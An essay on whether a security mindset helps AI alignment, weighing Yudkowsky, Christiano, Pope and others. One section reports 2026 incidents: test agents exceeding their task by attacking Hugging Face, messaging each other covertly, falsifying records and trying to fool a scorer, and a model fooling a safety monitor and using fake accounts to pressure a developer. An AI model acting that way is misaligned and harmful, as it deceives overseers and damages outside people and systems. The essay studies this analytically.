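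By then Yudkowsky was very pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Jakub Kraus recounts this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It is now on MIRI's website.

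Near the end of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Reading this document cannot make somebody a core alignment researcher." He said that would take "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He had worked out the contents without anyone arguing him into them, and he called this ability "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he didn't know how to train into others. He thought it was probably related to the security mindset. He also wrote that every candidate plan failed as soon as he pointed out the holes in it, and that humanity still had only one person who could have written the list.

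This claim combines the ability to discover a problem unprompted with the ability to judge a proposal. A student who would never have discovered the timing attack can learn about it in an afternoon, and may then notice the same weakness in other systems. Yudkowsky thought some of his analysis was mistaken, but wrote that noticing and fixing those mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. His main evidence was that nobody else had written one.

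Yudkowsky considered one other explanation, that someone else had the knowledge but couldn't write it up clearly. Other researchers may also have disagreed with much of the list, or seen little point in writing down what he was already known for saying. Christiano had published several detailed accounts of how alignment methods could fail, but hadn't arranged them into one list or reached the same conclusion about the odds. Nobody can now take Yudkowsky's test, because anyone who writes such a list today may have read his.

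In its 2025 revision of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI shortened the final section, cutting the passages about writing the list unprompted and about the opaque ability. The section still says that the field of AI safety can't recognise real progress.

### Writing the procedure down

Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems on human feedback, had already tried to describe how he finds flaws. In *My research methodology*, he alternates between thinking of an alignment method and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails. He counts a method as failing if it could produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if it is too inefficient to compete with less careful methods.

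Christiano starts with human feedback. Suppose a system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan with the best-rated video. The system may come to understand the world better than the raters. It could then find a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to tamper with the cameras. The faked scene could look better than any real outcome, so the system would choose that plan. Christiano thought this was fairly likely to happen eventually, but he only needed it to be consistent with what he knew.

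His next idea is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. This fails if the system learned things in training that no assistant can uncover, such as what code is running on a computer the cameras can't see. If people use that knowledge, the system may deceive them again, but if they refuse to use it, they may lose to competitors who do.

Christiano then considers searching only for models of the world that people can understand. In his failure story, the system describes everything in terms of atoms and reads its video data directly off them, without representing how the atoms relate to anything people care about. He finds this story impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. He replaces the atoms with concepts that are merely unfamiliar to people, and concludes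 that the revised story could happen.

This last step protects against false alarms, because the failure story has to withstand criticism too. Someone who only presumes that schemes are flawed has no comparable protection. Christiano also guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

A reader asked Christiano how his approach compared with ordinary paranoia and the full security mindset. He thought it was close to ordinary paranoia. He wrote that the further step comes after a researcher has searched for failure stories for a long time without finding one. The researcher then asks why they seem impossible and tries to write an argument that there can't be one.

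Demski turned the alternation into a game between two roles, taken from a research document on how to get AI systems to report what they know. Builder argues that a plan is safe, and Breaker looks for counterexamples. Demski thinks the game is a good way to understand Yudkowsky's security mindset. Builder needs the kind of positive argument described earlier, with few and very plausible assumptions. Demski also wants Builder to state those assumptions clearly, reason soundly from them, and reach a meaningful guarantee of safety.

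The number of assumptions matters because small doubts accumulate. If an argument rests on five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely, there is a 77% chance that they are all true. With twenty, the chance is 36%.

Demski also describes a way to build in some redundancy. Suppose there are three assumptions, and three separate arguments for safety that each need a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, each argument has an 81% chance of holding, but there is a 97% chance that at least one does. As with Amber's seven keys, most of that gain disappears if the assumptions tend to fail together.

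Breaker can attack an assumption by describing a plausible case in which it is false, or attack the reasoning by describing a case in which every assumption is true and the plan still fails. Demski argues that Breaker should keep looking for specific technical flaws even with only a vague sense that the whole plan is doomed. If that sense is wrong, Builder still benefits from the objections, and if it is right, Breaker can gradually rule out each version of the plan.

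One reader objected that the game encourages people to treat each speculative danger as settled, until they consider only contorted schemes. The reader argued that a system trained to approach diamonds might come to want either diamonds or reward, and that which one it wants may depend on details of the training that researchers can study. Demski replied that Builder is free to argue this and could also run the experiment, but he doubted that results from current systems would tell us much about far more capable ones.

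*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) adapts the game for beginners. It suggests that scientists usually develop judgment by trying things and seeing what works, but get little of this feedback when the technology doesn't exist yet. In its example, the builder proposes an AI system that only answers questions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The breaker points out that another company might build a more dangerous system six months later, and the proposal does nothing to stop it. The builder then suggests using the first system to warn about such projects and help persuade people to abandon them.

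The stopping rules are less balanced. The breaker's turn ends when the participant has become much more pessimistic about the proposal. If the proposal still seems to work, the participant should look for other kinds of flaw or ask other people to criticise it. The exercise ends when the proposal looks impossible to fix. It has no step for accepting a sound proposal, so it could train people to find flaws but not to recognise when there are none.

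### What remains tacit?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked Christiano's method but asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough that the researcher should go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't.

Shah pointed out that one story seems to fit every proposal: the designers failed to consider some situation, and the system does something terrible in it. Christiano wanted the story to explain what the system had learned and why that would lead it to kill people. Nobody can fill in every detail, so he has to decide when a story is concrete enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about this.

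The written procedure therefore leaves the critic to judge at least where to look for a failure and when a story is plausible enough to count. Researchers in other fields also rely on judgment to choose which hypotheses to test, but relying on it is more troublesome here, because a critic who misjudges plausibility may reject a good proposal and never find out. Even so, Christiano or someone else can point out errors in his stories, as happened with the atoms. A bare feeling that a proposal is doomed is much harder for other people to check.

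### Lessons from a security professional

elspood, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, described what might carry over to alignment in a June 2022 post that is also called *Security Mindset*. It contains some evidence from ordinary workplaces about how well people can learn the habit.

For every new feature, elspood asked developers to write at least three "abuser stories" about how someone could misuse it. For example, a customer might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items (more than many programs can count), pay minus $100 and ask for a refund, or put computer code in the order details. Most engineers still found the mindset hard to learn, but a team's chances improved greatly if it had one or two "champions" who learned it. elspood thought alignment teams would need such people to imagine entirely new kinds of failure.

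This fits Coral's view that the skill is uncommon, though one or two people per team is far more than one person in the world. elspood also found that how strongly an organisation's leaders supported security, including through incentives, was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects it had. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it.

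elspood drew another lesson from testing the same organisation every year. Its website let attackers submit code that would run in other visitors' browsers. Each year the developers blocked only the attack elspood had reported, and the next year elspood got in with another. The real solution was to encode whatever the site displayed so that browsers would treat it as text. elspood still recommends listing known attacks, because the industry needed to see many of them before most people understood the solution. Alignment researchers may get few real examples to learn from, and elspood feared that the first serious one could kill everyone.

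elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of mistakes impossible, and found practical ones for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. elspood expected alignment to be much harder, but couldn't say exactly how a catastrophe would happen, and relied on an intuition from 20 years of watching software fail. The experience is real, but it is experience of software that people attack. Its value for alignment depends on how similar the two problems are.

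In the comments, one reader suggested that few people criticise alignment proposals in detail because solving alignment would make them famous, while pointing out flaws mostly annoys people. The reader thought this could also explain why Yudkowsky had found it so hard to replace himself, since he had staked his reputation on the problem being difficult, which gave him an unusual incentive to find flaws. elspood suggested offering bounties for breaking proposals and raising them over time. The reader had already offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind. Nobody had taken up the offer, but it was on a profile page and another commenter hadn't known about it.

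## Is alignment enough like computer security?

Quintin Pope thinks giving an AI system good values is a different kind of problem from securing software, and that intuitions from security are a poor guide to it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he responded to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%.

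### Pope's case

Pope first observes that most fields aren't like computer security. He argues that if the security mindset helped with a wide range of problems, more people would have practised it and it wouldn't seem so unnatural. This argument is fairly weak, since few people use calculus either, and calculus is useful well outside mathematics.

Pope's example of raising children is better. It is the only process we know of that gives a general intelligence human values, and parents don't go about it like cryptographers. Pope imagined a parenting book that promised to teach parents to "provably" give their children exactly the goals they intend. A reader who lived with three small children suggested that he look into childproofing, but conceded that this wasn't necessarily about values.

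Pope also argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptosystem. Researchers can swap some parts of a trained network, join part of one network to part of another, or double a network's size before training it, and the result usually still works. In cryptography, even changing the order of two steps can be disastrous. For example, a website can protect passwords by adding a random string, called a salt, to each one before hashing it. Two people with the same password have different hashes, so a thief who steals a million hashes has to hash each guess a million times. If the site hashes the password first and adds the salt afterwards, the thief can strip off the salts and check each guess against the whole list at once.

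Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where analogies with bouncing balls or water waves soon mislead. He thinks machine learning's results are strange enough that people should be wary of applying intuitions from any other field.

But nobody chose the changes in his examples in order to do harm. The examples show that networks cope well on what Anderson and Needham called Murphy's computer, where faults occur at random, but they are weaker evidence about Satan's computer, where an adversary chooses the faults. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 numbers, and someone shifts each number up or down by the same tiny amount. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times that amount. If someone chooses the directions so that every shift moves the total the same way, it moves by 10,000 times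 that amount.

In online discussion of Pope's argument, one reader made a similar point with real cases. People can fool programs that recognise handwritten digits, and can beat superhuman Go programs with simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play. Another replied that these are mistakes and have nothing to do with a system pursuing the wrong goal. That's true, but these cases still show that a network can survive random damage and be easy to break on purpose.

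Pope's next objection is that alignment researchers, unlike security researchers, usually can't tell when they have broken something. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed aligning superintelligent systems by, roughly, rewarding them for making people smile. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky broke it. Yudkowsky's objection works only if the system would end up seeking whatever triggers the reward. Pope thinks a reward mostly strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so the outcome depends on the details of training. Hay's criticism of AIXI didn't have this weakness, because AIXI seeks reward by definition.

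Alignment experiments don't always settle disputes as clearly as a hacker usually can by reading someone their own password. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described "optimization demons", patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to persist and take over the search. Someone using the name DaemonicSigil then built a small example in which one appeared during gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become rarer as networks grow. People disagreed about what either experiment meant for real systems.

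### What does "99%" mean?

Pope's most important objection is that training contains no intelligence looking for flaws in the training method. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Pope says an alignment technique that produces a system with good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't change its behaviour to defeat the technique.

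If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If each attack on a defence independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 99% in 459. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will therefore almost certainly get in. They can then repeat the successful attack or tell other people about it, and the defence will fail against that attack every time. A developer who trains one system with a 1% chance of a bad result takes that risk only once.

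Part of this contrast comes from the number of tries, which matters even without an enemy. If developers independently train a hundred systems with the same technique, and each has a 1% chance of ending up with bad values, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Pope would be right that the hundredth system is no more dangerous than the first, but one bad system might be enough to cause serious harm if it is powerful.

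Developers also choose which systems to keep. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each with a 1% chance of having bad values, and releases whichever scores best on its tests. If bad values have no effect on the score, the released version still has a 1% chance of having them. If a version with bad values always scores best, perhaps because it is willing to cheat, that chance rises to about 18%, the chance that at least one of the 20 has bad values. The selection makes a bad release more likely even though nobody involved wanted one. Coral had this kind of case in mind when she told Amber that the optimization mattered more than the adversary.

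Pope suggests that developers could get from 99% to nearly 100% by training several systems and having them check one another. If three systems each fail independently 1% of the time, two or more will fail together about 0.03% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the systems tend to fail for the same reason, which is likely if they share a training method and most of their data.

A developer also has to establish the 99% figure. Even if they could always recognise a failure, they would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. But they might count some failures as successes, since, as Demski points out, a reward-seeking system can pass for a good one in training.

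Pope's 99% is a percentage of trained systems, and he accepts that a good system might still behave badly in some situations. He argues that people are like this too, since torture or starvation could make almost anyone act against their values, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. But people try to avoid being tortured, and Pope thinks the right question is whether an AI system steers towards or away from the situations that would corrupt it. He thinks a system that steers away is much easier to make than one that nothing could corrupt.

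He thought the chatbots of 2023 already did this to some extent. Users could trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but they had to come up with the tricks themselves. ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards ways of breaking its rules.

### The system being built is also a searcher

The usual reply to Pope is that the adversary to worry about is the AI system itself. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay about AI alignment, starts from an analogy that the computer scientist Stuart Russell often uses. He thinks safety should be part of building AI, just as making sure that bridges stay up is part of building bridges. The essay adds that AI is unusual because a slightly faulty system might act like a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses, hides them, and waits until it can collapse all at once. A useful AI system searches for ways to achieve things, so its designers have created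 the optimization pressure that they need protection from.

*AI safety mindset* places the difficulty before any opponent exists. It compares designing a cipher to withstand an intelligent opponent with designing an AI system so that it doesn't become one. This version of the analogy doesn't assume that an enemy is present during training, so Pope can't refute it just by pointing out that there isn't one.

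A reader told Pope that computer security deals with systems that think back, and that AI systems do too. Pope answered that the laws governing how training works don't think back, though a misaligned AI would. If someone created one, he said, they would be in an adversarial position and the security mindset would be appropriate. The reader agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone.

Pope and the reader still disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned system. The reader thought that most combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce one, so getting an aligned system would take the security mindset. Pope thought that far more combinations would produce an aligned system, because developers train systems mostly on human writing, which contains many examples of people acting on human values. He also cited a study of the language model RoBERTa. With little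 pretraining, the model learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of examples, but with more pretraining it learned the linguistic rule that the examples illustrated.

This is a disagreement about facts, and we can't learn much about them from security experience. The answer depends partly on what kind of search training is. Training searches for networks that score well. If some of those have bad values, it doesn't select against them, but it favors them only if bad values improve the score. Pope adds that a system shaped to score well needn't want to score well, just as water flows downhill but doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower.

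Some researchers expect training to produce an adversary, a system that understands the training process and manipulates it to protect its own goals. Pope gives several reasons to doubt this, including that such a system would have few ways to influence its own training.

Another reader thought that current systems seem safe only because they are weak. An annoyed kitten won't kill you, but an annoyed adult tiger might. Similarly, alignment techniques may work on a system that isn't thinking about them and fail on one that is. Pope's evidence from existing networks can't rule this out, but it doesn't show that the techniques will fail either, since a technique that keeps working would look the same so far.

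### Did Pope describe the same thing as Schneier?

Pope defined the security mindset as the premise that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of how difficult or valuable a direction in alignment research will be. One reader objected that Schneier meant something else, since only one of his examples involves a computer. The habit Schneier described doesn't depend on how neural networks respond when someone swaps their parts. Another reader said that asking how a proposal breaks, or what happens if the AI thinks about it, is a very basic skill in alignment.

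The objection is right about Schneier, and it makes Pope's examples from machine learning much less persuasive. Someone can know that a neural network differs from a cipher and still ask how it might fail.

But Pope's definition is close to the claim that matters when a critic can't fully explain why a proposal seems doomed. The critic is then relying on intuition, and intuitions trained on software that people attack will be reliable about alignment only if the two fields are similar in the relevant ways, which Pope disputes. He also questioned whether Yudkowsky's intuitions about machine learning had proved accurate.

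### A circular argument

Pope assumes that the case for the security mindset depends on alignment resembling computer security. One can also argue for the mindset using arguments about AI, but then the mindset can't provide much independent support for those arguments.

Yudkowsky uses "deep knowledge" to mean general principles that rule out many plans at once. In an online discussion of the idea, one participant said that people without the security mindset tend to assume an unstoppable AI would do what humans want because humans built it. According to the participant, the mindset lets people see that most possible AIs would wreck what humans value, and that building a good one is like writing software for a space probe when humanity can launch only one.

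The essay's author, who shared much of Yudkowsky's concern, called this a shallow argument that undersold the real reasons for worry and had them the wrong way round. The author listed four:

- Developers can't write down everything they want, so a system has to fill in the gaps.
- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to do things that people would object to, such as gathering resources.
- A slightly wrong description of what people want tends to fail badly when a system optimises hard for it.
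- A system can understand what people want without caring about it.

If those arguments are sound, they justify approaching AI with a security mindset, but the mindset alone doesn't establish them. The author drew a comparison with password security, where a suspicious person won't worry that hackers could read passwords from people's minds unless the person has some reason to think mind-reading is possible. The author added that Yudkowsky himself had wanted to build a powerful AI before he came across these arguments. The other participant agreed that someone with the mindset who didn't know the arguments could miss much of the danger.

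The practical risk is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose you think a proposal is equally likely to succeed or fail. You then hear the four arguments, which raise the odds of failure to 4 to 1, or 80%. A respected critic tells you that the proposal is doomed. If you treat this as new evidence of the same strength, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the critic expects failure because of the same four arguments, you have learned nothing and should stay at 80%.

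The critic could still add something by pointing out a flaw specific to the proposal, as Hay did with AIXI. A good record of judging earlier proposals would also count, if later events had shown who was right. Without either, agreement among people who all accept the four arguments is mostly evidence that they accept those arguments.

### What AI agents did in 2026

When Pope wrote in 2023, chatbots had few chances to act against anyone. By 2026, companies were running AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and some of these agents broke into real computers.

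The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

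The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI hadn't set up this check, and that the agents could simply have handed in the answers.

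Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found this motive in 97 of them, though many had other motives too. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and occasionally one refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering telling a human in about 1,300 records, and none did. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, mostly as small experiments in fooling the scorer. Agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about deceiving people.

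That last finding is less certain than the others. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". It does support Yudkowsky's central point about search. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they don't seem to have been hostile to it, but their search for a passing score led them to attack it. In 2023 Pope could say that the cleverness in attacks on ChatGPT's rules came from its users, but in this incident it came from the agents.

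The message board also let the agents combine their separate attempts into the kind of search that defeats a 99% defence. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.5% chance of finding a way through some barrier, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one would find it, and that agent could tell the rest. The attack grew in roughly this way. One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and then hundreds joined in.

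However, the agents didn't behave quite like AIXI. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a system that maximized only its own score wouldn't do. This fits Pope's view that training produces a mixture of tendencies, but it isn't very reassuring.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four smaller incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only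 when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic called this recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models, and no goals beyond the assigned task. These findings are evidence against a hidden adversary in these four cases, and Pope could fairly describe the cases as ordinary faults in training.

Anthropic later tested whether an AI monitor, which reviews what other models do, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real persuaded the monitor too. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A security engineer would want to know about this weakness whether or not the model meant to exploit it.

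Comparisons between models give Pope his best support. He had argued that when systems learn bad habits, the main lesson is to avoid rewarding them for bad actions. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its production models, and none of them attacked. A version that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score) attacked in 38% of runs. In another simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. If changes in training can move the rates this much, developers can make progress by ordinary trial and error, at least on failures that they know to look for. Anthropic had not detected these failures in its testing before release.

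Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns another incident, which occurred in tests of Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This deception is closer to what an attacker does than any of the reckless but open behaviour described in the September assessment.

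XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models do better because their training has improved or because they realise they are being tested. Pope's optimism depends on the first explanation. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. It would then behave badly in tests only a tenth as often as it does when it doesn't think it is being tested. A developer who kept changing the training until the test results looked good might mainly be selecting models that were better at recognising tests.

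## Can the claim be shown wrong?

Developers who suspect that a model is gaming their tests can design better tests, but it is less clear how anyone would test a critic who calls a proposal doomed but can't fully explain why.

People who distrust such critics have three complaints, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that Yudkowsky and his supporters describe the skill in a way that makes anyone who disagrees seem to lack it. The second is that the flaws these critics predict would show up only in superhuman AI, when it would be too late to learn from them. The third is that if most proposals are bad, a critic can be right nearly every time by rejecting everything.

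### When disagreement counts as incompetence

Coral says that people without the skill have trouble recognising it in others. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that noticing and fixing the mistakes in his list takes the same ability as writing it. Anyone who accepts both statements can answer a researcher who thinks the list is wrong by saying that the researcher can't see why it is right.

Yudkowsky made a milder version of this argument on the podcast, saying that optimists hadn't yet met the real problems of alignment and were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope called this patronising, though he granted that it might be true. His better answer was an example from history. Experienced learning theorists used to expect, for theoretical reasons, that very large neural networks would memorise their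 training data and do badly on anything new, and they were wrong. Critics of deep learning could therefore have been wrong about it even if its enthusiasts did lack experience.

Suppose 100 researchers read a proposal and ten of them think it is doomed. If we call those ten skilled for thinking so, then every skilled researcher will agree that the proposal is doomed, even if it is sound. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that it is doomed. We have to identify the skilled researchers in some other way before asking what they think. Chess ratings, for example, depend on games won, so a player doesn't become a master by saying that a position is lost.

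This complaint is about how people argue for the skill, which might exist even if some of them argue badly. Defenders of the skill can answer by naming a sign of it that doesn't depend on agreeing with them.

### Flaws that only superhuman AI would show

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds tools for automating work with AI, stated the complaint about untestable flaws most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It reviews the case Yudkowsky and Soares made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

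Barnett and colleagues wrote that the book's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence, and they compared the book's method to theology. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. But the book's argument is about what training does, and people can already study the systems that training produces.

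Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly and many different goals could lead it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues replied that you could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but they argued that a poisoning plot is implausible without some specific sign of one.

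The cookie example is a good answer to the claim that "many goals could produce this behaviour" is enough to justify suspicion, but a weaker answer to the book as a whole. We trust the coworker because we have met thousands of people who shared food and almost none who poisoned it, and nobody has that kind of experience with superhuman AI.

S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers an essay by Barnett and colleagues paragraph by paragraph. They had pointed out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. If so, we would expect few plots from current models whether or not their goals are dangerous.

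That reply is reasonable, but the book's online appendix lists misbehaviour by real models in support of its theory, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If misbehaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely, at least slightly.

A theory can lose credibility gradually, without a single decisive refutation. Suppose you give the theory a 50% chance of being true, and you think a new model has a 30% chance of doing something seriously alarming if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. An alarming model should raise your confidence to 75%, and a well-behaved one should lower it to about 44%. If ten models in a row behaved well, and each was a separate test, your confidence should fall to about 7.5%. These figures are invented, but anyone who counts the alarming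 models as support for the theory needs some figures of this kind.

Pope had noticed Yudkowsky resisting a similar trade. Yudkowsky said on the podcast that he was surely wrong about something, but that mistakes in a first rocket don't usually make it go twice as high on half the fuel. Pope answered that this is true of the engineer who says the rocket will fly, but that Yudkowsky is the onlooker who says it will crash, and the rocket's chances go up if the onlooker is wrong about how rockets work. Pope could make sense of Yudkowsky's remark only if Yudkowsky had first given humanity about a one in a million chance and then found evidence that raised it to one in 10,000.

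Pope seems right about errors in the arguments for doom, but an error in a plan for building AI might well make things worse.

The two sides also disagreed about what the misbehaviour showed. Barnett and colleagues thought everything on the list was distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. S.K. responded by pointing to GPT-4o, a chatbot that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also thought that Grok had become MechaHitler after merely being told not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and that almost no person would react like that.

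Neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien. People have done nearly everything at some time, so a theory that AI has human drives fits almost any misbehaviour. That makes it about as hard to refute as the theory Barnett and colleagues were attacking. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as disastrous.

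A more useful disagreement concerns timing. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have to solve alignment while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the solution then has to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They expect AI systems to spend time being, like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that time people could observe failures and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

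S.K. responded with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step and doesn't notice when the AI turns against it, because researchers can no longer read the AI's reasoning. A story can't show that this is likely, but it does show that Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on dangerous tendencies becoming visible while people can still correct them. Researchers can investigate that now by checking how often they catch a flaw in a model before it does harm.

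Yudkowsky's general defence against demands for earlier predictions is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. This is sometimes true. A doctor may be sure that an untreated infection will kill a patient without knowing which day. But the doctor's confidence comes from earlier patients, and there are no earlier cases of superhuman AI to learn from.

### Interests on both sides

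Much of the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum was about money. Mechanize's long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy, and one reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay doubted that people in that business could judge the risks soberly. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they said the risk was low.

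Barnett acknowledged that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his. But he said he had publicly argued for them since at least 2023, and hadn't planned to start an AI company until shortly before Mechanize began. Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 when he realised that alignment might be necessary, and in the early 2020s when he decided that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time.

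Both histories suggest that the views came before the money. Money and reputation can still make a view harder to give up, and both sides have plenty of each at stake. But readers can check whether a theory makes predictions without knowing who pays its authors.

### A critic who always says no

Suppose 95 of 100 alignment proposals are flawed. Critic A rejects all 100. Critic B rejects 80 of the flawed ones and one of the five sound ones.

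| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals rejected | 95 of 95 | 80 of 95 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts | 95 | 84 |

A is right more often, but A's verdicts are useless, because A would have said the same thing about any proposal. The likelihood ratio measures how much a rejection should change our minds:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{flawed})}{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{sound})}$$

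For A this ratio is 1/1 = 1, so A's rejection leaves the odds unchanged. For B it is (80/95)/(1/5), or about 4.2. If we initially thought a proposal was equally likely to be flawed or sound, B's rejection would raise the chance of a flaw to 81%.

When 95% of proposals are flawed to begin with, B's rejection is less informative, since it raises the chance of a flaw only to about 98.8%. B's approval is more useful here. Of 100 proposals, B approves 19, of which four are sound, so approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 5% to 21%. A developer deciding what to work on for the next year would therefore much prefer to have B's judgment.

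A's policy could still be sensible if a bad proposal might kill everyone and we didn't have to choose any proposal. But then we would be following A because of the stakes and the high failure rate, and wouldn't need A to have any skill.

It is also hard to tell whether a real critic is more like A or B. B's likelihood ratio depends heavily on how B judged just five sound proposals. If B had rejected two of them instead of one, the ratio would fall to about 2.1, and if B had rejected none, it would be infinite. We would need many sound proposals to measure accurately how often a critic rejects them, and alignment researchers don't have even one that everyone accepts as a full solution. Yudkowsky's statement that every candidate plan failed once he pointed out the holes is therefore consistent with great skill, but Critic A would say the same thing.

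A reviewer's reasons can distinguish skill from automatic rejection. If A rejects every proposal but correctly identifies the flaw in 60 of the 95 bad ones, A has learned something that automatic rejection couldn't reveal.

### Proof of concept

Computer hackers have a rude rule, "POC or GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept or get out". A proof of concept is a working demonstration that someone can exploit a claimed flaw. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a post by someone familiar with the security industry, recommends the same discipline for alignment.

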